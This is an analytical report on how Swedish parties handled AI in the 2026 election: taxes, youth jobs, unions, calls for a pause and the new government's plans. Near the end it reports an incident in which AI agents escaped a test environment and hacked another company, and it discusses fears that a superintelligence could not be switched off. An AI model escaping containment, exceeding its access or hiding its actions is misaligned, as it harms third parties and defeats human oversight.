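A listener took the problem to the final debate. If taxes on work pay for welfare and people work less, what should Sweden tax instead? Mårtensson asked who wanted a major review of the tax system. The Social Democrats, the Left, the Greens and the Centre raised their hands; the Moderates, the Christian Democrats, the Liberals and the Sweden Democrats did not. This was exactly the line between the opposition and the governing side, so the vote probably reflects their old disagreement about taxes at least as much as their views on AI. (When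 she asked about a pause in developing the most powerful systems, only the Greens' hand went up.)

Ardalan Shekarabi, the Social Democrats' labour market spokesperson, said the tax system from the early 1990s no longer holds up. Jessica Rosencrantz, for the Moderates, replied that the tax burden was the lowest in fifty years and warned of a tax shock from the left. A listener had asked what Sweden should tax, but her answer was about the overall level of taxation. A review could shift taxes away from wages without raising the total.

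The parties that wanted a review had few proposals for it. Malin Östh of the Left called for a digital tax but conceded that her party had no proposal aimed at AI. The Centre's representative wanted to tax platforms whose algorithms harm children. If such taxes were levied on sales in Sweden, companies would find them harder to escape than taxes on profits, which would partly address the problem of mobile capital. But a bank that replaced half its clerks with its own software would not pay either tax.

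Almega accepts part of Nordström Skans's diagnosis but draws the opposite conclusion to the left's. Joyce proposes making a temporary cut in employers' payroll contributions for 19- to 23-year-olds permanent and extending it to more young people. Joyce would later cut the contributions for all employees by three percentage points, phasing this in as the budget allows. Cheaper labour would give firms less reason to automate, but until it had that effect the state would collect less from the tax base that Nordström Skans worries about.

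### Beginners

Shekarabi also spoke about disappearing junior posts. He wanted trainee jobs modelled on the home-PC reform, a late-1990s tax scheme that helped employees get a computer at home. Anton Bylin of the Greens, who was at university when ChatGPT arrived, said that firms harm themselves when they save on entry-level jobs. He described the first year at a workplace as an investment in people, and said that all firms lose if they all skip it.

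Bylin's last point is the stronger argument for political action. Beginners can leave for a competitor once they are trained, so each firm gains by letting others train them, until there are too few experienced people for anyone to recruit. A firm that bore the whole loss from this shortage itself would have reason enough to hire beginners without political action.

*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best Swedish evidence on whether junior posts are disappearing. The researchers first examined 4.6 million job advertisements to see whether AI explained why there had been fewer of them since 2022. The Riksbank began raising interest rates in April that year, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any effect of generative AI should appear after ChatGPT's release. Advertisements for the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by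 about 12 per cent relative to the others after the rate rise. They fell by another 6 per cent or so after ChatGPT, but that drop was small enough to be due to chance. With a different measure of exposure, more of the decline came after ChatGPT.

They then used monthly register data on everyone employed in Sweden to compare more and less exposed jobs at the same employer, so a bad year for a whole company cannot produce the pattern they found. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of jobs had fallen by 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. The relative fall was 4.9 per cent for those aged 26 to 30, while employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3 per cent.

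Something other than AI might still explain why fewer young people work in jobs exposed to it. Lodefalk and colleagues did not observe which employers used AI or track where the young people missing from these jobs went instead. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also developed differently before ChatGPT, although for young people the earlier trend went the other way. Swedish employment protection favours those who have been employed longest, so job cuts can fall on beginners. The figures end more than a year before the election.

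The researchers and the council presented the study on Dagens Nyheter's debate page on 16 March 2026. AI Sweden's *Op-ed: AI is changing the labor market landscape for youth* (2026) reports a fall of up to 5.5 per cent in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but does not mention that the fall is relative to less exposed occupations. If young people's employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 6 per cent, their employment in exposed ones would hardly have changed.

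Studies in Denmark and Finland found less evidence of an effect on jobs. Joyce describes a Danish study of 25,000 employees at 7,000 workplaces, in which chatbots saved people in eleven exposed occupations 2.8 per cent of their working time but had no significant effect on hours or wages. Finnish researchers found no sign that AI was pushing young people out of work. Both studies covered 2023 and 2024, and the Swedish decline sped up only from 2024, so timing may explain some of the difference.

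People who already have jobs seem to be managing. TRR, which helps laid-off white-collar workers, found that those from occupations highly exposed to AI took no longer than others to find new work. Bunge describes the pattern as "no hire, no fire", meaning that employers do not dismiss young people in exposed jobs, but getting a first job seems harder. TRR's figures could not show that difficulty because they cover only people who have lost a job.

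Whole industries give a less clear picture. Joyce compared growth in output and employment from 2022 to 2025:

| Industry | Highly exposed jobs | Output | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 84% | −2.1% | +6.6% |
| Information and communication | 77% | +20.1% | +1.1% |
| Legal, financial and technical services | 64% | +13.5% | +4.5% |
| Real estate services | 28% | +10.2% | −0.7% |

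The information and communication industry seems to match what Nordström Skans fears, because it produced a fifth more with almost the same number of people. Joyce notes that the industry was also recovering from a weak period. Among the four industries, employment fell only in the one least exposed to AI and grew most in the one most exposed, so exposure alone has so far been a poor guide to changes in employment.

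### Who should learn what, and who should pay

The parties disagreed about how early training in AI should start. Johan Britz, the Liberal employment minister, wanted to keep AI away from the youngest pupils so that they would first learn to count, write and read. He said they would never be able to use AI tools sensibly without those basics. Ruderstam (2026) reported in *S: Feltänk att ha skärmfri skola under AI-omställningen* that Shekarabi called a screen-free school misguided during an AI transition that will affect the labour market for decades. Today's seven-year-olds will start work in the late 2030s at the earliest, with tools that nobody can teach them now. This supports teaching them the basics first, as Britz wanted, but it is a weaker argument for keeping AI from fifteen-year-olds.

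For adults, much of this is up to unions and employers, who settle pay and many working conditions in collective agreements with little state interference. Swedes call this the Swedish model. Martin Linder, a former chairman of the white-collar union Unionen, argued in Arbetsvärlden's *Ett nödstopp för AI skulle stärka svenska modellen* in October 2026 that AI was putting that model to the test. The emergency stop in his headline is a matter for unions and employers and concerns AI that directs and monitors people's work, not the development of new AI models.

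Linder complained that AI had been absent from the election campaign and might also be absent from the autumn's wage negotiations, and he blamed optimism. Swedish unions like to say that they fear the old technology, not the new, but he thought this made sense only while losing a job was bearable. Unemployment benefit now drops to 70 per cent after 100 days and 65 per cent after 200. A private-sector white-collar worker on the median salary, he wrote, gets less than half of that salary from day 201.

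Linder also questioned an agreement he had helped negotiate. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, unions accepted somewhat weaker job protection in return for better opportunities to retrain for a new job mid-career. He now expects knowledge of one's own workplace to become more valuable, because somebody has to instruct AI systems and judge their work. People would then need training for their current job more than for a new one, and that training is the employer's responsibility.

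Almega had set out its position five months earlier. Joyce also expects AI to change more jobs than it replaces and wants more training for people in work, but he wants taxpayers to share the cost. Under his proposal, companies that buy courses for their staff would get half the price back as a tax reduction.

TechSverige, the tech companies' employer organisation, is equally confident that people will keep their jobs. Its *AI och arbetsmarknaden* (2026) cites a study by the consultancy PwC in which AI mainly changed tasks and raised productivity instead of replacing whole roles. Tang, however, places all IT professionals in the group that AI is more likely to replace.

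Simon Vinge of the graduate union Akademikerförbundet SSR objected in a September 2026 debate article in Arbetsvärlden, *Chefen vill att du använder AI*, that managers tell staff to use AI under vague rules and leave them responsible for the mistakes. Two months later, in *Lita inte på Anthropics prospekt*, he argued that an AI company's promises of good behaviour cannot replace unions and democracy as a counterweight.

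Unions have not used much of that power yet. In *AI kommer i små steg*, Feldbaum (2026) reported in November that AI was in use at 83 per cent of workplaces with a local Unionen club, up from 67 per cent a year earlier by Joyce's figures. He also reported that only 16 per cent of the clubs had negotiated about it. Unions told him that AI arrives in small steps, which makes it hard to know what to negotiate. Swedish law requires employers to negotiate before making important changes to their operations, but new features in office software seldom look like important changes.

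## Calls for a pause and the parties' answers, from the 2026 campaign to the new government

TechSverige shared Linder's view that the campaign neglected AI, complaining in August in *How Sweden Can Remain a Strong Tech Nation* (2026) that the election debate largely overlooked AI and digitalisation. Yet its comparison of the parties, *Tech Election*, describes AI as a recurring theme in their proposals on everything from welfare to security. The two accounts are compatible, because a party can promise that AI will relieve pressure on the health service without having to argue about AI itself.

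Some members of the Riksdag had been more specific. *För en säker och hållbar AI*, a motion from the 2025–26 session by Leila Ali Elmi and other Greens, proposed that independent reviewers check the safety of the most powerful AI systems and that every AI system have an off-switch that works in an emergency. *En tillförlitlig, konkurrenskraftig och hållbar svensk AI-politik*, a motion by the Sweden Democrat Rashid Farivar, asked for a national AI committee, a task force attached to the prime minister's office and a national plan. Both motions came from individual members, so neither committed a party to its proposals.

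Kristersson's government had adopted its AI strategy in February 2026. The aims listed in the Ministry of Finance's *Sweden's AI Strategy in five minutes* (2026) include making Sweden one of the world's ten leading AI countries. The ministry also wanted to maximise the benefits of AI "while managing the risks".

### Häggström and RegleraAI.nu

Olle Häggström, professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers, introduced the idea of a pause to Ekot's election series. He appeared in the first programme, two weeks before the party debate. According to Heath, Häggström puts the risk of things going really badly for humanity at a double-digit percentage and wanted to hear that the parties took this risk seriously.

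He had held this position since at least 2023, when he signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on all AI labs to stop developing advanced AI for six months. *Open AI research the only way forward*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA), puts the number of supporters at more than 50,000 and explains that the pause was meant to give society time to work out how to regulate the technology. Sara Mazur, who chaired the Swedish AI research programme WASP, told IVA that she welcomed the debate and was pleased that work on useful technology was continuing.

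Mathias Sundin, a former member of parliament for the Liberals, rejected the letter more bluntly. FUF, an association that follows development issues, quotes him as writing in Aftonbladet that the development of AI is not a threat and needs no pause. What matters, in his view, is that the right actors use AI in the right way.

Häggström's percentage is a judgement, because there are no earlier cases to count. Someone else could estimate one per cent from the same evidence. But his request to the parties doesn't depend on the exact figure. Any government would want to discuss an application for a nuclear power station with a one per cent risk of destroying the country, and would refuse the licence.

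In 2026 he was also one of the three leaders of RegleraAI.nu, a new single-issue party. Its founder, Axel Wennström, is an AI safety engineer in San Francisco. The third leader, Hugo Eberhard, develops algorithms and once won the International Mathematical Olympiad. The party had no connection to any of the eight parties in the Riksdag.

RegleraAI.nu opened its appeal to voters by claiming that the 2026 election could be Sweden's last. It argued that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, and that experts believe this could destroy humanity within a few years. It also warned that criminals or hostile states could use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the labour market might change too fast for the welfare state to cope.

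Its main demand was an international agreement to ban the development of superintelligence and pause what the party called reckless AI development. Sweden would invite other countries to talks, on its own and through the EU, and persuade them to put pressure on Washington and Beijing. The pause would apply to developing new and more capable systems, and people could go on using existing ones. The party agreed that AI can do a lot of good. It also wanted Sweden to set up a national AI safety institute, as the United States and Britain have done, to gather expertise and help test new systems.

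The party did not define how capable a system must be before the pause applies, or explain how to verify that the United States and China were complying. Any treaty would have to settle both. The party did refer to a statement, signed by more than 130,000 people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and under control, and strong public support.

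RegleraAI.nu disagrees with the Green motion on this point, although both come from people who worry about powerful AI. Ali Elmi and her colleagues wanted an off-switch that always works. RegleraAI.nu thinks nobody knows how to switch off a superintelligence safely, since it would be much cleverer than the people trying to do so. If the party is right, the Green proposal is useful for today's systems but not for the ones the party fears most.

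RegleraAI.nu won no seats on 13 September. Valmyndigheten, the Election Authority, reported 6,834,413 voters, a turnout of 84.9 per cent, in its announcement of the final result, *Valresultat fastställt i 2026 års riksdagsval* (2026). A party normally needs 4 per cent of the national vote to enter the Riksdag, which was about 270,000 votes in this election.

RegleraAI.nu's failure is weak evidence of what voters think about a pause. The party was so new that it was asking volunteers to help distribute its ballot papers, and people who wanted a pause but also cared about taxes or crime had good reason to choose a party that could win seats.

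### One hand out of eight

In the final debate on 5 September, Erika Mårtensson asked the party representatives to raise a hand if they thought pausing development of the most powerful systems would be a good idea. Anton Bylin of the Greens was the only one of the eight who did.

The count comes from Heath, who published his account the same day. Ruderstam described the exchange about screens in schools the same way but did not report on the pause. Heath thinks a pause is unrealistic, so he was not writing as a disappointed supporter of one.

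A show of hands is a crude measure of opinion. Mårtensson asked only whether a pause would be a good idea. She did not ask whether it was achievable, or specify whether it would apply to Sweden, the EU or the whole world. Some politicians might not have raised their hands because they had never thought about a pause, or because they would welcome a global one but saw no chance of getting it.

The vote also reflected the views of the parties' supporters rather poorly. In SOM-institutet's survey, Sweden Democrat supporters were more likely than Green supporters to call AI a threat to humanity.

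Erik Slottner, the Christian Democrat minister responsible for digitalisation, was asked about researchers who see AI as a threat to human existence within the coming four-year term. His answer had several steps:

1. He did not share the researchers' assessment.
2. If they were right after all, development was moving very fast in other parts of the world.
3. It would be naive to think that a single Swedish minister could influence the government of China.
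4. In that case, "the race is already run".

He added that the members of Unesco had agreed on guidelines for AI, though it remained to be seen whether dictatorships would follow them.

Slottner's argument depends mostly on its first step, for which Heath records no reason. That step covers only the years up to 2030, the period Slottner was asked about, while Häggström's percentage, as Heath reports it, has no date. A person can doubt that AI will threaten humanity before the next election and still think the risk over several decades is ten per cent. RegleraAI.nu had made the question easier for Slottner to answer by tying its own warning to the next few years.

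The third step is true, but the party's plan was for many countries to apply pressure together, and nobody had proposed sending one minister to persuade China. The plan may well fail, and Slottner could have argued that it would. The fourth step follows only if stopping the race is the only thing worth doing.

Niels Paarup-Petersen of the Centre Party argued instead that the United States and China would continue whatever others did, so development would take place among those who do not play by the rules. This is a strong objection to a pause by Sweden or the EU alone, which would also achieve little because the leading developers listed by RegleraAI.nu are all American or Chinese. But the party calling for a pause wanted an agreement that included both countries, and under such an agreement they would not be continuing. Paarup-Petersen needed to show that they would never sign one, or that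 they would sign and cheat. Both are quite possible, but they are predictions, and Sweden would learn something about whether they are right by seeking an agreement.

Neither reply touches the party's other demand. Sweden can open a safety institute without asking anyone's permission.

Heath agreed with both politicians that a pause was unrealistic, and with Slottner that Sweden does not decide what Americans and Chinese build. But he objected to the conclusion, writing that being unable to abolish a risk does not mean being unable to deal with it. Countries cannot abolish pandemics, wars or financial crises either, so they build up their capacity to detect them, limit the damage, defend themselves and recover.

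The government was already doing this for one kind of AI risk. In July it had instructed the national cybersecurity centre to coordinate work on security connected with new AI models, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen agerar för att stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026). Three days before the debate, it announced plans to have the armed forces and FRA, the signals intelligence agency, develop AI-supported cyber defences, according to Regeringskansliet's *Sveriges cybersäkerhet ska stärkas med AI* (2026). This fits Heath's point, because ministers prepared even though they had no more power over the companies building those models than Slottner has over China.

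His comparison is limited because pandemics and financial crises leave survivors who can rebuild. If the disaster Häggström has in mind is extinction, two of Heath's four capacities, limiting the damage and recovering from it, are of little use, so people would have to notice the danger in time and prevent it. Preparedness is therefore a good answer to cyberattacks, fraud and mass unemployment, but it can't adequately replace prevention in the worst case. Someone who takes that case seriously would want both preparedness and prevention, as RegleraAI.nu did.

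Heath also disliked the word "race". In the first programme Sylvia Schwaag Serger, a former member of the AI Commission, had compared AI with steam power and electricity, adding that it spreads faster and can improve itself. Building on her comparison, Heath argued that a race has a finishing line and a winner, whereas nobody won or paused electrification. In his view, the institutions people built around electricity, such as power companies, safety rules and new occupations, determined its effects on society.

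The comparison with electricity is helpful for thinking about schools and workplaces. For the question of a pause, Schwaag Serger's addition matters more, because AI, unlike electricity, can help design better versions of itself. RegleraAI.nu fears that people will use AI to build a more capable AI, use that one to build the next, and keep going until progress outruns human control. The party pointed out that AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. Institutions took decades to form around electricity, and whether they can form around AI depends on how fast this process goes.

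Mårtensson had also given the parties a concrete incident to respond to, in which AI agents escaped from a test environment that summer and hacked another company. According to Heath, nobody really took it up. Those who discussed safety talked about defence, institutes and competitiveness, and nobody addressed the risk that a system might act on its own and hide what it had done. He attributed this to habit, since politicians have had generations of practice at debating tax.

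### Other voices and other worries

Ivar Arpi made a similar complaint in *AI-revolutionen kräver mer än politikersvar* (2026), published in the online magazine Kvartal four days before the election. He wrote that Swedish politicians want to step on the accelerator while the AI companies are asking for brakes. The companies warn that humans could lose control, yet in the Swedish campaign the subject soon turned into a dispute about business conditions. Arpi asked how anyone can make politics out of an upheaval that follows neither national borders nor the division between left and right.

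The debate on 5 September supports Arpi on the second half of that question. The Social Democrats, the Left and the Centre joined the Greens in the show of hands on taxes, but only the Greens backed a pause. Arpi's contrast between politicians and companies is slightly oversimplified, since a company that asks to be slowed down usually keeps building in the meantime. Still, the other seven parties were in the odd position of being less willing to endorse a pause than some of the people whose work it would stop.

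The editorial page of Expressen, a liberal newspaper, had also written about the escaped AI agents, in a column by Rutger Brattström that RegleraAI.nu cites as a source. The headline called the incident a horrifying blunder, but alarm at a security failure does not necessarily mean support for a pause.

Other participants in the radio series worried more about power than about extinction. Marie Eneman, who studies the use of AI in the police, asked how public scrutiny would keep up with the state's growing ability to watch and sort people. Swedish police have been allowed to use real-time facial recognition since July 2026. Heath asked who controls democratic debate when it takes place on platforms owned by others and influenced by algorithms and language models. Mårtensson put neither question to the parties. Heath wrote that the debate treated the state as a buyer of welfare technology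 and a provider of schooling, but not as an institution that must answer for its own power.

Swedish politicians could act on these questions more readily than on Häggström's. Nobody could have replied that the matter was up to China, because the Riksdag decides what the Swedish police may do.

### "An offensive agenda for AI"

The election left the Moderates, the Christian Democrats, the Liberals and the Sweden Democrats with 173 seats, two short of a majority. Kristersson resigned on 17 September and led a caretaker government for more than two months while the parties negotiated. His new government had a different partner, the Centre, which had been in opposition.

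The Riksdag rejects a candidate for prime minister only if at least 175 members vote no, so a candidate does not need a majority in favour. Riksdagen's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026) reports 127 votes in favour and 158 against on 30 November, with 63 abstentions and one member absent.

| Party | Seats | For a pause, 5 September | Vote on Kristersson, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
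| Social Democrats | 99 | No hand | No |
| Moderates | 70 | No hand | Yes |
| Sweden Democrats | 62 | No hand | Abstained (one absent) |
| Left | 30 | No hand | No |
| Centre | 25 | No hand | 16 yes, 7 no, 2 abstained |
| Christian Democrats | 22 | No hand | Yes |
| Greens | 22 | Hand raised | No |
| Liberals | 19 | No hand | Yes |

The Sweden Democrats could have stopped him by voting no. The four governing parties have only 136 seats between them, so any AI policy that costs money will need support from outside the government.

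Their coalition agreement, Moderaterna's *Regeringens inriktning*, mentions AI in the passage on a stronger economy. The parties promise policies for growth, investment, competitiveness and jobs, together with "an offensive agenda for AI". In Swedish politics, "offensive" means ambitious. The means they mention are tax cuts, simpler rules, lower costs for companies and a better supply of skilled workers. The agreement's list of great challenges facing the country includes the security situation, an energy crisis, climate change and an ageing population, but not AI, so the four parties evidently think of AI mainly as a source of growth.

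Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, the leader of the Centre Party, became business minister and deputy prime minister on 4 December, with responsibility for AI and space. In August she had discussed AI, access to capital and conditions for companies on TechSverige's podcast. When Viggo Cavling (2026) asked her about the new job for *Nya näringsministern*, an analysis for the business site Realtid, she said she considered AI the government's most important issue "in the same way as cutting emissions", and that it must colour everything the government does.

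The day before, Cavling had talked to a well-known AI entrepreneur who expected mass unemployment within a few years and wanted to tax robots and software to pay for welfare. Cavling guessed that this was rather far from the government's policy, and the agreement's promise of lower taxes suggests he was right.

The new government mainly emphasises growth, judging by the agreement and Thand Ringqvist's brief. Security comes second, mostly through cyber defence work that the previous government began. The plans do not visibly address control over the most powerful systems, the subject of Häggström's question in September, when none of the four governing parties raised a hand.

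Thand Ringqvist's comparison with emissions is probably more awkward for the government than she intended. Sweden cannot decide how much China emits either, yet the same coalition agreement binds the government to Sweden's climate law and promises to make the country a strong voice for high climate ambitions in the EU and internationally. The four parties therefore accept that a small country should press large ones to change course on climate, an idea Slottner and Paarup-Petersen treated as hopeless when it concerned AI.

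They could defend the difference on the grounds that every tonne of carbon dioxide Sweden does not emit helps a little, whatever others do, while a pause that one leading country ignores might only change who gets to superintelligence first. That is a reason not to pause alone, but a weak reason to stay silent in international talks, where Sweden gives up nothing by arguing for a common limit.

On the day the government took office, Göran Hådén of the campaign group Pause AI Sverige called for a government of national unity, the kind Sweden had during the Second World War. In *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten*, a debate article in the newspaper Syre, Hådén (2026) argued that AI is developing faster than society's ability to control it and that the danger requires cooperation between the political blocs. The group called demonstrations for the next day, Saturday 5 December, in favour of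 pausing the AI race.
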